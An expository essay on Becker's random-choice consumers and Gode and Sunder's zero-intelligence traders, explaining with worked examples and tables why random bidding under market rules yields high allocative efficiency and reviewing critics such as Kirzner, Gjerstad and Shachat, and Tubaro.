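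Becker published a short reply in February 1963. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer say he did not acknowledge the difficulty in it, and they suspect he was tacitly relying on something like Walras's auctioneer, who adjusts prices from outside. Kirzner's rejoinder appeared alongside the reply, and a one-page comment by John Chant followed later that year. When Becker reprinted his article in a book in 1976, he did not mention the exchange with Kirzner.

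Kirzner also claimed more broadly that Becker implicitly assumes that people pursue objectives and are therefore rational, as Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet summarize it in their introduction to the 2009 edition of Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960). This claim is less convincing, at least about demand, because the averages in the table follow from the budget and the random draw, whatever the households want. Liberty Matters, though sympathetic to Kirzner, concedes that Becker would win if purposefulness were merely a general category, since his formulas work without it. On this view, purposes matter because particular entrepreneurs use them to create new markets, whereas Becker's model takes markets as given.

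The objection about prices does limit what Becker showed. He explained why buyers as a group respond sensibly to a price, but not how the price is set. Explaining that without assuming rationality would require mindless traders who name prices themselves, as Gode and Sunder's programs do.

### What a random demand curve cannot measure

Economists use demand curves not only to predict sales but also to infer what goods are worth to people and to calculate their gains and losses. When the price of food doubles, the area under Becker's curve between the two prices is 50 × ln 2, or about 35. If consumers maximized, this would be a fair estimate of each consumer's loss from the price rise. It doesn't measure the loss to random consumers, because they never compared the food with what else they could have bought.

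Smith gave each trader a card with a value on it, so the gains from trade were well defined however the traders behaved. Becker's households have no assigned values, so his argument cannot show that a market of random consumers is efficient. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer conclude that economists who drop the assumption of rationality can still claim that the market is orderly, but not that it is optimal.

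The statistician Cosma Shalizi goes further in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). He thinks that institutions explain the results in Becker's paper, since budgets that people can't exceed and losses that firms can't run forever are facts about how capitalism is organized. Becker had hoped to protect standard theory by showing that its predictions survive even if its account of households is wrong. Shalizi replies that it is strange to keep an assumption because it is superfluous. That seems right about the slope of demand, though the assumption of rationality may still be useful for predicting something that random choice doesn't.

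### The random consumer as a benchmark

Becker noted that a falling demand curve fits rational and irrational households equally well, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. A test of rationality has to compare what one person chooses from several different budgets.

On the two budget lines above, a consumer might buy 30 units of food and 70 of everything else at the old prices, with an income of 100, and then 60 and 30 at the new prices, with an income of 150. The consumer could have afforded the other basket each time, since the second would have cost 90 at the old prices and the first would have cost 130 at the new prices. No stable ranking of baskets explains both choices. They violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out such reversals.

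The two budget lines cross at 50 units of food. A random consumer's choices are inconsistent only if they buy less than 50 units on the first line, which has a chance of one half, and more than 50 on the second, which has a chance of one third because that line ends at 75. The chance of both is one in six, so five out of six random consumers look rational.

Other pairs of budgets do not make a reversal much more likely. Let f be the fraction of the line with cheaper food that lies on the low-food side of the crossing, and let g be the same fraction for the line with more expensive food. The chance of a reversal is f(1 − g). The line with more expensive food ends sooner, so g is larger than f, and the chance stays below f(1 − f), which is never more than one quarter. With two goods and two budgets, at least three quarters of random consumers will pass.

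Stephen Bronars proposed a procedure to address this worry in 1987, in a comment on tests of consistent choice that Hal Varian had published five years earlier. The researcher simulates consumers who choose at random from the same budgets as the real subjects and counts how many break the rules. The more of them that do, the stronger the evidence of consistent choice when the real subjects pass. Adding budgets makes the test harder to pass by luck, because each new choice can contradict any earlier one. Researchers have since run consistency tests of this kind on many groups of people and on language models.

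Becker used the random consumer to show that demand theory does not depend on rationality, and later experimenters used it as a rival model for testing rationality. Ivan Moscati and Paola Tubaro trace this change in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2011) and survey six experiments that compare the two models. The "as-if" defense holds that people do not consciously maximize, but that their choices can be explained as if they did (Moscati and Tubaro, *Random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, 2009). They judge this defense "weak" in several senses and argue that it has had a bad influence on how economists design experiments.

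Becker's other household, the inert consumer, shows why doing better than a random chooser on this test proves little. An inert consumer who starts with less than 50 units of food keeps the same basket at the new prices, so no choice is reversed. One who starts with more than 50 units can no longer afford the old basket, so choosing a different one does not contradict the earlier choice. The inert consumer passes the test every time without maximizing anything.

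## How well do random traders do in the same auction?

Gode and Sunder's work began with a class on computer trading, as Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*. They later described it as combining Becker's random choice with Smith's double auction.

### A class on program trading

When the stock market crashed in 1987, the press and most of the official investigations blamed computer programs that placed orders automatically. Sunder was skeptical because he thought that if such programs mimicked human intelligence, they should produce the same results as people, only faster. He designed a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University, partly to learn what happens inside a double auction and which strategies make money there. He already had software for running experimental markets on networked computers, and he and Gode extended it so that programs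 could trade too.

In 1989 six buyers and six sellers, most of them MBA students, first traded by hand. Each buyer had private values for several units, each seller had private costs, and they had to trade their units in order. One seller's first unit cost $34 and the second $46. Supply and demand crossed between $82 and $86. The traders didn't know this, but their prices quickly settled in the low eighties, as expected from Smith's work.

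Sunder then asked each student to write a trading program. The programs had little in common with one another, or with the way the students had traded at the keyboard. Prices started near $100, the middle of the permitted range, and soon fell to between $82 and $86. They stayed more volatile than when the students traded themselves, and each trade took many more bids and asks.

The students found the programming hard and wanted their teachers to enter a program too. Gode and Sunder wrote one with a one-line strategy, which picked a random price at which it would not lose money. They filled a market with twelve copies of it and kept the supply and demand curves the same. Prices varied more than in either of the other markets but still came close to the equilibrium. Efficiency was about 99 percent, almost the same as when the students traded by hand.

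Gode and Sunder were convinced that their software had a bug. They spent months checking the programs, data and analysis, and found many bugs, but none that changed the result. A small mathematical model then persuaded them that the result was not absurd, and they presented it at a conference at the University of Arizona. Someone there suggested that the result might depend on the particular supply and demand curves, so they ran more markets. They circulated a working paper (Gode and Sunder 1991), and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the article two years later.

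In the market that surprised the teachers, their program traded only with copies of itself, never against the students. The 99 percent therefore describes a whole market of random traders, and we can't infer from it whether anyone could make money by bidding at random against people.

### The program and the rules

Gode and Sunder used two versions of the program. In the constrained version, ZI-C, a buyer whose next unit has value v bids a random number between 0 and v, and a seller whose next unit costs c asks a random number between c and 200, with every price in the range equally likely. In the unconstrained version, ZI-U, buyers and sellers draw from the whole range up to 200, whatever their values and costs.

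A ZI-C seller with a cost of $34 asks $117 on average and never less than $34. A ZI-U seller with the same cost asks less than $34 about one time in six.

Each bid, ask and trade is for one unit. When a bid and an ask meet or cross, the two traders exchange the unit, and by the usual priority rule they trade at the earlier of the two prices. The trade also cancels all other bids and asks, so the remaining traders have to submit new ones.

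To repeat the experiment, LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, gathered the remaining rules from several articles. The software puts the traders in a random order and asks each for a price. If everyone has had a turn and nobody has traded, it deletes the orders and makes a new queue. Traders may not resell units. Gode and Sunder described cancelling orders as a simplification, but it also gives unlucky traders another random draw after each trade. LiCalzi and colleagues found that the result depends heavily on this rule.

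### A trading period by hand

The market with five buyers and five sellers is small enough to run on paper. Prices go from 0 to 11, so that the buyer with value 10 and the seller with cost 1 have equally wide ranges to draw from. The decimals of pi, 141592653…, can serve as random digits, taken three at a time. The first digit determines the trader. An even digit means the buyer with that value (0 stands for 10), and an odd digit means the seller with that cost. The other two digits set how far up the trader's range the price lies. The first three digits, 141, give the seller with cost 1 and a price 41 percent of the way from 1 to 11, which is 5.10. If the chosen trader has already traded, nothing happens.

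With ZI-C traders, these are the main events in the first 51 draws.

| Draw | Trader | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seller, cost 1 | asks 5.10 | Lowest ask |
| 3 | Buyer, value 6 | bids 3.18 | Highest bid |
| 11 | Seller, cost 5 | asks 5.12 | Does not count, since 5.10 is lower |
| 12 | Buyer, value 8 | bids 6.72 | Buys at 5.10; other orders lapse |
| 22 | Seller, cost 3 | asks 3.56 | Lowest ask |
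| 29 | Buyer, value 10 | bids 3.40 | Highest bid, just too low to trade |
| 33 | Buyer, value 10 | bids 6.70 | Buys at 3.56; other orders lapse |
| 37 | Seller, cost 5 | asks 5.78 | Lowest ask |
| 51 | Buyer, value 4 | bids 3.24 | Highest bid |

Each of the two trades produces a gain of 7, so the market has made 14 of the possible 15, an efficiency of 93 percent. But one of the trades took place at 3.56, below the equilibrium range of 5 to 6.

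Only one more trade is possible, between the buyer with value 6 and the seller with cost 5. Its price must lie between 5 and 6, so the last price of the period will be an equilibrium price even though no trader knows what that is. The trade may take a long time. If each of the two draws one price, the chance that they can trade is 1 in 72, and after a hundred draws from pi they still have not traded. But the trade would add only 1 to the total gain.

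Gode and Sunder's programs had 30 seconds per period, so the number of draws depended on the computer's speed, and LiCalzi and colleagues could not determine it. *Institution vs. Behavior* (2023), a later simulation with the same bidding rule, uses 10,000 steps, which would make the third trade practically certain. SERC's teaching page *Zero-Intelligence Trading in Markets* has a version that runs in a browser.

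Now let the same 51 draws direct ZI-U traders, who draw from the whole range from 0 to 11.

| Draw | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Price | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 4.51 | 5 |
| 11 | 2 | 5 | 8.69 | −3 |
| 16 | 8 | 3 | 9.24 | 5 |
| 33 | 10 | 9 | 4.84 | 1 |
| 51 | 4 | 7 | 2.75 | −3 |

Everyone trades, four of the ten traders lose money, and the total gain is 5, or 33 percent of the maximum. Other random numbers would have led to the same total, because any ZI-U buyer can eventually trade with any ZI-U seller.

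### People and programs in five markets

Gode and Sunder ran five markets with different supply and demand curves, each with twelve traders. In every market they compared ZI-U programs, ZI-C programs and people, who were graduate business students and had four minutes per period. Ladley (2012) summarizes the results in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*.

| | ZI-U programs | ZI-C programs | People |
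|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Below 90% | Close to 99% | Close to 99% |
| Prices | No convergence | Noisy, but closer to equilibrium late in a period | Converge quickly |
| Spread of profits | Widest | Narrower, steady over the periods | Narrower, tends to fall slightly |

The last row refers to a measure that Gode and Sunder called profit dispersion. If trader i actually earns aᵢ and would have earned πᵢ had every trade taken place at the equilibrium price, the dispersion among n traders is

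√( Σ (aᵢ − πᵢ)² / n ).

Profit dispersion is zero when everyone earns exactly what competitive theory predicts. Unlike efficiency, it reflects how traders divide the gains. In the hand-run market, where the equilibrium price is 5.50, dispersion is 0.91 for the ZI-C traders and 3.50 for the ZI-U traders. Much of the ZI-U figure comes from the buyer who paid 8.69 for a unit worth 2. The ZI-C figure comes almost entirely from the sale at 3.56, which did not reduce the total gains but shifted 1.94 from the seller to the buyer compared with a sale at the equilibrium price.

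The dispersion showed a weak tendency to fall from one period to the next in the human markets but not in the random markets, as expected from programs that start every period the same way. Gode and Sunder took the difference as a sign that memory or strategy matters here.

ZI-C prices converge toward equilibrium within a trading period, but not from one period to the next. Tubaro reports that Gode and Sunder measured how far prices typically lay from equilibrium and found that the distance shrank as more trades took place within a period. The same happens in the hand-run market, where the last trade can only happen at a price between 5 and 6. When the next period opens, everyone has their old values and costs back, and prices scatter as widely as before, whereas Smith's students had learned from the earlier periods.

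Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, simulated 150 periods with ZI-C traders and computed the standard deviation of prices in each. The median was 8.53, against 1.70 for people. The human figures come from periods 6 to 15, when people had had time to learn, so the gap in a first period might be smaller. But learning over several periods is part of what Smith had found, and with a fivefold difference it is hard to say that Zi-C prices converge in his sense. Gjerstad and Shachat compare the random market to a grain exchange where the price is $624 in the morning, $371 ten minutes later and then $736, day after day.

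### What Gode and Sunder claimed

Gode and Sunder compare three kinds of trader to separate the sources of efficiency. People and ZI-C programs trade under the same limits, so any difference in their results must come from what people add, such as memory, learning and the wish to make money. ZI-U and ZI-C programs both choose prices at random, so the ban on losing trades must account for any difference between them. Gode and Sunder regarded this ban as "market discipline" because a market can refuse trades that people couldn't pay for.

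By this calculation, the ban on losses adds at least nine percentage points of efficiency and human abilities add almost nothing. Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency of double auctions comes mainly from market discipline, and that the effect of human motivation and thinking has "a second-order magnitude at best". In their closing paragraph, quoted in Choo's lecture slides *Asset Market Experiments*, they hoped to reconcile economic theory with its behavioral critics. Even if the critics are right that people do not maximize, the theory could still be right about markets, because total gains can be nearly as large as possible without anyone trying to maximize. The article's subtitle is more modest and describes the market as a "partial substitute" for individual rationality.

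The claim about efficiency has good support in these five markets. But random programs already reach 99 percent, so even very clever people could add only one point and would look unimportant on this measure. Showing that thinking matters little in general would require markets where random traders do badly.

The claim about prices is weaker, because in the same data people's prices were much steadier than the programs' prices. Brewer, Huang and colleagues observe in *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (1999) that Gode and Sunder themselves emphasized efficiency more than price convergence.

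The nine points that the ban on losses adds can also be credited to the market, but only if the ban is a market rule. If Tubaro is right that the ban is a feature of the traders, the credit for those points goes to them.

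## Why do random bids produce an efficient allocation?

The ban on losing trades cannot by itself explain an efficiency of 99 percent, because the five pairs who gained only 1 each also obeyed it. Sunder lists three ways a market can waste gains from trade. Traders may make deals that lose money, a buyer and a seller who could both gain may never agree on a price, and extramarginal traders may take the places of intramarginal ones. The ban prevents only the first, so other rules must limit the other two.

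### What each rule adds in the five-unit market

If a referee pairs the five buyers and five sellers at random and forces every pair to trade, the total gain is always 5, because it depends only on which units trade.

Now suppose that traders refuse to trade at a loss, and that a pair always trades if some price suits both. The buyer with value 10 can trade with any of the five sellers, for a gain of 9, 7, 5, 3 or 1, which averages 5. The other buyers will sometimes draw a seller whose cost exceeds their value.

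| Buyer's value | Chance of a trade | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 in 5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 4 in 5 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 3 in 5 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2 in 5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 in 5 | 0.2 |

The average total is 11, or 73 percent of the maximum. Three pairs trade on average, which is the right number, but they often include the wrong people. When each unit's value or cost is measured against the equilibrium price of 5.50, intramarginal units that nobody trades account for 1.4 of the missing 4, and extramarginal units that do trade account for 2.6.

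Random traders are not that good at finding a price, however. If each pair gets one random bid and one random ask, drawn as the ZI-C programs draw them, even the buyer with value 10 and the seller with cost 1 agree only 40 percent of the time. The market then makes about 2.5 on average, an efficiency of 16 percent, which is worse than forcing everyone to trade. Repeated bidding brings the average back to 11, because a pair that can keep drawing will eventually find a price that suits both.

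Repeated bidding does not fix the wrong pairings. Price priority helps by favoring the buyer with value 10 over the buyer with value 4. If the five buyers bid at random up to their values, those with higher values are much more likely to make the highest bid.

| Buyer's value | Chance of the highest bid |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 6 | 14% |
| 4 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.2% |

One of the two extramarginal buyers holds the highest bid in only 3.5 percent of rounds, whereas a lottery would pick one of them 40 percent of the time. The same percentages apply to the sellers, because their costs mirror the buyers' values.

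Displacement becomes more likely later in the period, but by then there is less surplus left to lose. Once the buyers with values 10 and 8 have left, the extramarginal buyers have a 36 percent chance of making the highest bid. Suppose the buyer with value 10 has bought from the seller with cost 1, and the buyer with value 8 from the seller with cost 5. If the buyer with value 4 now buys from the seller with cost 3, the buyer with value 6 cannot trade, because the remaining sellers have costs of 7 and 9. The total surplus is then 13 out of a possible 15, or 87 percent.

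Resale would correct such a mistake, since the buyer with value 4 could resell the unit at a profit. Gode and Sunder do not allow resale, partly because it is often impractical for services and perishable goods, and partly because with enough time it would make every market fully efficient and leave nothing to study.

### A floor of 75 percent

The harm from displacement depends on how many extramarginal traders there are and how much they value the good. In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?* (1997), Gode and Sunder complain that economists often ignore extramarginal supply and demand, which doesn't affect the competitive equilibrium. They explain efficiency by a trade-off between how likely a displacement is and how much surplus it loses.

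In the simplest case, one seller can supply one unit at no cost. One buyer values it at 1, and n other buyers each value it at b < 1. If a lottery assigns the unit, one of the lower-value buyers gets it with probability n/(n + 1), which reduces the gain from trade by 1 − b. When n is large and b is close to 0, the lottery loses nearly all of the possible gain on average.

Now the seller holds a sealed-bid auction. Each buyer submits one random bid between zero and their own value, without seeing the other bids. The highest bid wins, and bids are binding.

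1. With endless rivals, at least one of them will bid almost exactly b.
2. The buyer with value 1 wins only by bidding above b, which happens with probability 1 − b. The chance of displacement is therefore b.
3. A displacement costs 1 − b, so the expected loss is b(1 − b).
4. This product is largest when b is one half, where it equals one quarter.

The expected efficiency is never below 75 percent. Rivals who value the unit at 0.1 would waste most of the gain if they won, but they win only one time in ten. Rivals who value it at 0.9 win nine times in ten, but then the market loses only a tenth of the gain. The market rules and the random draws make larger losses less likely, and Sunder stresses that no trader weighs the profit from a bid against its chance of success.

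With n rivals, the expected loss is b(1 − b) × n/(n + 1), so with one rival it is at most 12.5 percent. The auction must also collect the bids before comparing them. If the seller takes whichever bid arrives first, the chance of displacement goes back to n/(n + 1), as in the lottery.

Price priority favors high bids, so it favors high values only if bids rise with values. As Tubaro points out, random bidding up to one's value has this effect because buyers with higher values draw from a wider range. If the buyer with value 1 never bid above 0.4 and at least one rival with value 0.5 always bid 0.45, the market would waste half of the gain every time, though nobody would break a rule or lose money. The 75 percent is therefore a minimum for random bidders, and cleverer bidders could do worse.

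### Adding asks and more rounds

In a double auction the seller also names a price, which at first makes matters worse. With one buyer of value 1 and one seller of cost 0, a random bid is at least as high as a random ask only half the time. Sunder gives 50 percent as the lower bound on efficiency if the auction ends after one round. (In his one-unit model, endless extramarginal traders on both sides can in fact lower it a little further, to about 46 percent.)

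More rounds quickly raise the chance that the lone buyer and seller trade. If the best bid and the best ask stand until somebody improves on them, the chance that the pair has still not traded is 1 in 2 after one round, 1 in 6 after two and 1 in 20 after three. Given enough rounds, only displacement can reduce efficiency, and Sunder puts the minimum at 81 percent for a synchronized double auction, in which everyone submits a price before the highest bid is matched with the lowest ask.

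He does not show the algebra, but a short calculation gives the same number. It uses the seller with cost 0, the buyer with value 1 and the endless rivals with value b, and the best prices again stand. Each round has three possible outcomes.

- The buyer with value 1 bids above b. No rival can ever beat this bid, so this buyer will get the unit, now or later.
- That buyer bids below b, and so does the seller's ask. A rival has the highest bid and gets the unit. The chance of this is b².
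- That buyer bids below b and the seller asks for more than b. Nobody trades, and the next round starts with the same chances. This happens with probability b(1 − b).

If d is the chance that a rival eventually gets the unit, then d = b² + b(1 − b)d, which gives

d = b² / (1 − b + b²).

The expected loss, (1 − b)d, is largest when b is about 0.64, at just over 19 percent, so the minimum expected efficiency is about 81 percent. If unsuccessful prices lapsed after every round, the minimum would be 79 percent.

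| Rivals' value b | Loss if a lottery decides | Loss in a sealed-bid auction | Loss in a synchronized double auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 21% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 9% | 9% |

The double auction loses less because a rival can take the unit only if the buyer with value 1 bids low and the seller's ask is also low. In a sealed-bid auction, a low bid from that buyer is enough.

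These results do not apply exactly to Gode and Sunder's 1993 markets, where a trade took place as soon as a bid and an ask crossed. Sunder expects such a continuous auction to be somewhat less efficient, because an extramarginal buyer can trade before a better bid arrives. It has the advantage of revealing prices sooner.

Repeated bidding matters in larger markets too. In *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, LiCalzi and Pellizzari stopped traders from drawing new prices after each trade and found that the no-loss constraint was no longer enough to produce an efficient allocation. The continuous double auction was still more efficient than the other sequential trading rules they tested.

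### Why the observed figure is 99 percent

These floors are far below 99 percent because they describe a worst-case market. Only one unit is worth trading, so a single mistake can waste a large share of the possible gains. There are also endless extramarginal buyers, all with the value that reduces efficiency most. In a market with many units, extramarginal buyers are most likely to displace the intramarginal buyers whose values are closest to theirs, and each such displacement loses little compared with the gains from all the other trades.

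Extramarginal traders can also be on both sides of the market. If an extramarginal buyer takes a unit, the buyer who missed out may still be able to trade with an extramarginal seller, which recovers part of the loss.

Gode and Sunder's programs also benefited from the order in which they traded. Each had several units and had to trade the most profitable first, which leaves few extramarginal units on offer at the start of a period, as Gode and Sunder (2003) explain in *Double Auction Dynamics*. They tested this rule using supply and demand curves from an earlier experiment by Smith and Williams. Efficiency fell when they spread the same units over more traders, with one unit each, and fell further when they then added more extramarginal units.

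The original supply and demand curves also made high efficiency easier to reach. They had only six extramarginal units, all with values or costs close to the equilibrium price, so efficiency would have been 88 percent even if every unit had traded. In the version with more extramarginal units, the corresponding figure was 56 percent. The way the experimenters assigned units may therefore explain part of the 99 percent efficiency in the 1993 markets. A fair test of a market's rules needs many extramarginal traders, each free to trade from the start.

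### Why prices narrow within a period

Price priority also explains why random traders' prices tend to get closer to equilibrium as a period goes on. The buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs are likely to trade first, and once they leave, the remaining traders have less room to disagree. If the five-unit market followed this order exactly, the trades would be these:

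| Trade | Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Possible prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 3 to 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 to 6 |

Economists call this order the Marshallian path, after Alfred Marshall, whose *Principles of Economics* (1890) described trade as a series of separate bargains. The early prices can be almost anything, but the last trade must happen at an equilibrium price.

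Random traders follow the path only loosely. In the hand-run market, the buyer with value 8 traded before the buyer with value 10, though the last possible trade was still between value 6 and cost 5. In a less lucky period, the last trade might be between value 6 and cost 1, at any price from 1 to 6. The narrowing of the price range is therefore a tendency, visible in averages over many periods. Whether it counts as convergence is disputed.

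If trading in this order helps a market reach equilibrium, then disrupting the order should make equilibrium harder to reach. Collins, James and colleagues (2020) tested this with people in *Attainment of Equilibrium via Marshallian Path Adjustment*. They used a posted-offer market, in which only sellers name prices and buyers arrive one at a time. Five buyers valued a unit at 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. Five sellers, who all had the same cost in any given round, each decided whether to produce a unit and then posted a price for it. In some sessions the buyers queued from highest value to lowest, which forces the market onto the Marshallian path. In others they queued at random. Each session lasted 96 rounds.

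The order in which buyers arrive affects which prices are profitable. Suppose a unit costs 4 to produce, three sellers have each produced one and ask 4, 4 and 6, and three buyers have values 8, 6 and 4. If the buyers arrive in order of value, the first two buy at 4 and the third refuses to pay 6, so the seller who asked 6 loses the cost of the unit. If they arrive in random order, the buyer with value 4 is first or second two times out of three and buys at 4, which leaves a buyer with a higher value to pay 6. Random arrival therefore gives sellers more reason to charge above the competitive price.

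Collins and colleagues found that the value-ordered queue helped markets reach competitive equilibrium, and they argue that this one rule can determine whether a market converges. Earlier experimenters had found that posted-offer markets perform poorly and tended to blame the rule that only one side sets prices, once per round. Collins and colleagues think the lack of a value-ordered queue is the more likely cause. Because earlier studies with such queues had used only robot buyers, Collins and colleagues ran sessions with both human and robot buyers to separate the effect of the queue from the effect of using robots.

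The experiment shows that the order of trade matters when an experimenter imposes it. It cannot show how closely a double auction produces that order on its own, though Collins and colleagues cite earlier work in which the data looked consistent with that order. They also suggest that buyers with more to gain may respond faster, which could produce the order among people. This is close to Smith's idea that prices move in response to the gains still available.

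### Price ceilings that should have no effect

Random traders can also help explain an experimental result that puzzled economists. In competitive theory, a price ceiling set slightly above the equilibrium price changes nothing, since nobody needs to trade above it. The economist F. M. Scherer predicted in 1970 that sellers would use such a ceiling as a signal and keep their prices close to it. In laboratory double auctions in the early 1980s, however, these ceilings pushed prices down, away from the limit.

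Gode and Sunder repeated the experiment with ZI-C traders, using Smith and Williams's supply and demand curves. The equilibrium price was 46.5 and the price ceiling was 47. The traders drew prices as before, and the market rejected any bid or ask above the ceiling. Over 100 periods the average price fell from 46.5 to 45.01.

| Effect of the ceiling on people | Also with random traders? |
|---|---|
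| Prices lie mostly below the ceiling, away from it | Yes |
| Prices rise during a period | Yes |
| Later prices vary less than early ones | Yes |
| Efficiency stays close to 100% | Yes |
| Buyers gain at the sellers' expense | Yes |
| Differences in bargaining skill persist | No |
| Prices overshoot when the ceiling goes | No |

The two failures are unsurprising, because the programs all bargain alike and cannot remember a price ceiling after it is removed. The agreement is also only qualitative, and the third effect appears among random traders even without a ceiling.

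An example with one buyer, who values the good at 1, and one seller, whose cost is 0, is enough to explain why a price ceiling lowers prices. Without a ceiling, they trade at 0.50 on average. If the market rejects every price above c, all trades take place between 0 and c, and the average falls to c/2. The ceiling rules out high prices that random traders would otherwise have agreed on early in the period, even though it doesn't change the competitive price.

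Prices rise during a period because the order of trade changes. Suppose two buyers have values 1 and 0.7, two sellers have costs 0 and 0.3, and the price ceiling is 0.5. The market rejects half of the bids from the buyer with value 1, but only two-sevenths of the bids from the buyer with value 0.7. The buyer with the lower value is therefore more likely to trade first, which reverses the Marshallian path on the buyers' side. That buyer probably trades with the seller whose cost is 0, at a price between 0 and 0.5. The other buyer then trades with the seller whose cost is 0.3, at a price between 0.3 and 0.5.

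A price ceiling can reduce efficiency by making extramarginal buyers more likely to trade. Gode and Sunder simulated a seller with cost 0, a buyer with value 1 and an extramarginal buyer with value 0.4. Without a ceiling, efficiency was about 91 percent. With a ceiling of 0.4, it fell to about 55 percent, because the market accepted every bid from the extramarginal buyer and rejected 60 percent of the other buyer's bids.

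The result depends on whether the market rejects bids above the ceiling or lowers them to it. If it lowers them, efficiency in this example stays at about 91 percent. A ceiling can also raise efficiency. In a market with one extramarginal seller, whose cost is 0.6, and no extramarginal buyer, lowering the ceiling towards 0.6 raised efficiency from about 91 towards 100 percent because it kept that seller out.

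The experimenters who first saw these effects thought that the ceiling forced sellers to open with lower asks and that buyers responded with lower bids. Gode and Sunder's simulation shows that prices can fall without anyone responding to the ceiling, though people may have responded as well. Gode and Sunder think the effects appear because people do not adjust enough to cancel out the change in the rules. In support, they point out that a ceiling imposed after prices have settled at equilibrium has no effect on people. Random traders never settle, so the same ceiling would lower their prices in every period.

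## Which assumptions does the result rest on?

In all of these simulations, including those with price ceilings, the random traders never offered to trade at a loss. Each trade also cancelled all standing orders, so everyone still in the market could draw a new price. Critics argue that these two conditions account for much of the efficiency that Gode and Sunder credited to the double auction.

### Cash and value

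Gode and Sunder (1993) call the ban on losses a budget constraint because, according to Tubaro, they thought a trader who lost money could not settle the account. Other economists adopted the term. Larry Samuelson, for example, wrote in 2005 that "traders' budget constraints" help push the double auction towards efficient outcomes.

The economists Gjerstad and Shachat object that a budget constraint would not stop a buyer from paying too much. Let b be a buyer's bid, M the money the buyer brings to the market, and v the value of the unit to that buyer. An exchange has good reason to insist that b ≤ M, because a buyer who bids more than M may be unable to pay. But this keeps bids at or below value only if M ≤ v, which means that nobody may bring more money than the unit is worth to them. Gode and Sunder's constraint needs both conditions:

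b ≤ M ≤ v.

Trades can settle without requiring a buyer's cash M to be no more than the buyer's value v. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that to enforce M ≤ v, an exchange would have to ask buyers their values, search them for extra cash and confiscate any it found. Buyers could still get around the rule by lying about their values.

In the hand-run period with ZI-U traders, the buyer with value 2 in the five-unit market paid 8.69. If this buyer had 20 in cash, the exchange could check the cash and the payment would go through, leaving 11.31. But the exchange's records would not show that the buyer lost 6.69 on the trade.

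A settlement rule does even less to prevent sellers' losses, because a seller settles by handing over the unit. If the seller with cost 9 already owns a unit and sells it for 4.84, the sale satisfies the rule. Tubaro notes that for goods people already own, "cost" means the least the owner would accept, which is as private as a buyer's value.

Suppose the traders in the five-unit market face only a cash limit, with each buyer having 4 more than the unit is worth to them and each seller able to afford to accept 4 less than cost. The buyer with value 2 can then bid up to 6, and the seller with cost 9 can ask as little as 5. Any buyer can therefore trade with any seller, and given enough time all of them do. The total gain is 5, or 33 percent of the maximum, the same as when the traders had no limit.

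Gode and Sunder's reading does fit some traders. A dealer who has a customer willing to pay 2, and no other funds, cannot pay 8.69 for the unit, and a lender who knows about the customer can refuse to advance more than 2. For this dealer M equals v, so the settlement rule and the no-loss constraint set the same limit.

A settlement rule restrains traders with savings only after their losses have used up those savings. Tubaro cites 1987 auction experiments in which John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin allowed people to bid more than their value. Each person began with a cash balance, and anyone whose balance fell to zero or below had to stop bidding. Under this rule, the buyer with value 2 would drop out after three purchases like the one above. The buyer with value 8, who paid 9.24 in the same period, would also drop out eventually, so bankruptcy can remove buyers whose units should trade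 in equilibrium.

### Improving without maximizing

If the no-loss constraint is not a market rule, it must describe how the traders behave. Gjerstad and Shachat equate it with individual rationality, the game theory term for accepting only trades that leave one no worse off.

They show this by writing down the buyer's utility, which is the buyer's money plus the value of any unit bought. Before the trade, it is M. After buying at price b, it is M − b + v. The buyer is no worse off exactly when

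M − b + v ≥ M, which means b ≤ v.

The buyer's cash M cancels out. A budget constraint, by contrast, is a statement about M. The argument for sellers is similar.

Gjerstad and Shachat draw a different conclusion from Gode and Sunder's data, attributing the gap in efficiency between ZI-U and ZI-C traders to the traders' behavior. They also reject the claim that ZI-C traders do not seek profits, because these programs accept only offers that do not leave them worse off.

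Gjerstad and Shachat also say that individual rationality is "both necessary and sufficient" for an efficient allocation. They support this with a 1975 theorem by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter about traders who make random proposals but never propose anything that would leave them worse off. Under weak conditions, these traders reach an allocation in finite time in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

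The claim that individual rationality is necessary and sufficient for efficiency is too strong. As LiCalzi and colleagues describe the theorem, it requires that people can keep retrading without limit, and Gode and Sunder forbid resale. Without resale, individual rationality is not sufficient. The five badly matched pairs all obeyed it and reached an efficiency of 33 percent. It is not strictly necessary either. If the buyer with value 10 pays 11 to the seller with cost 1, the buyer loses money, but the trade still adds 9 to the total gain. The constraint helps efficiency mainly by keeping extramarginal traders from bidding high enough or asking low enough to trade.

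Tubaro agrees that the constraint belongs to the traders, but stresses that it is weak. In her terms, ZI-C traders are utility-improving but not utility-maximizing. A buyer who values a unit at 10 and pays 9.90 while someone else is offering it at 5.10 is not maximizing, but is still better off than before.

She finds the same kind of trader in the work of Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about the value of roads and bridges in the 1840s. Dupuit's buyers will pay any price up to the value they place on a good. His demand curve shows the maximum people will pay, which is also how Smith cautiously read his own stepped demand curves.

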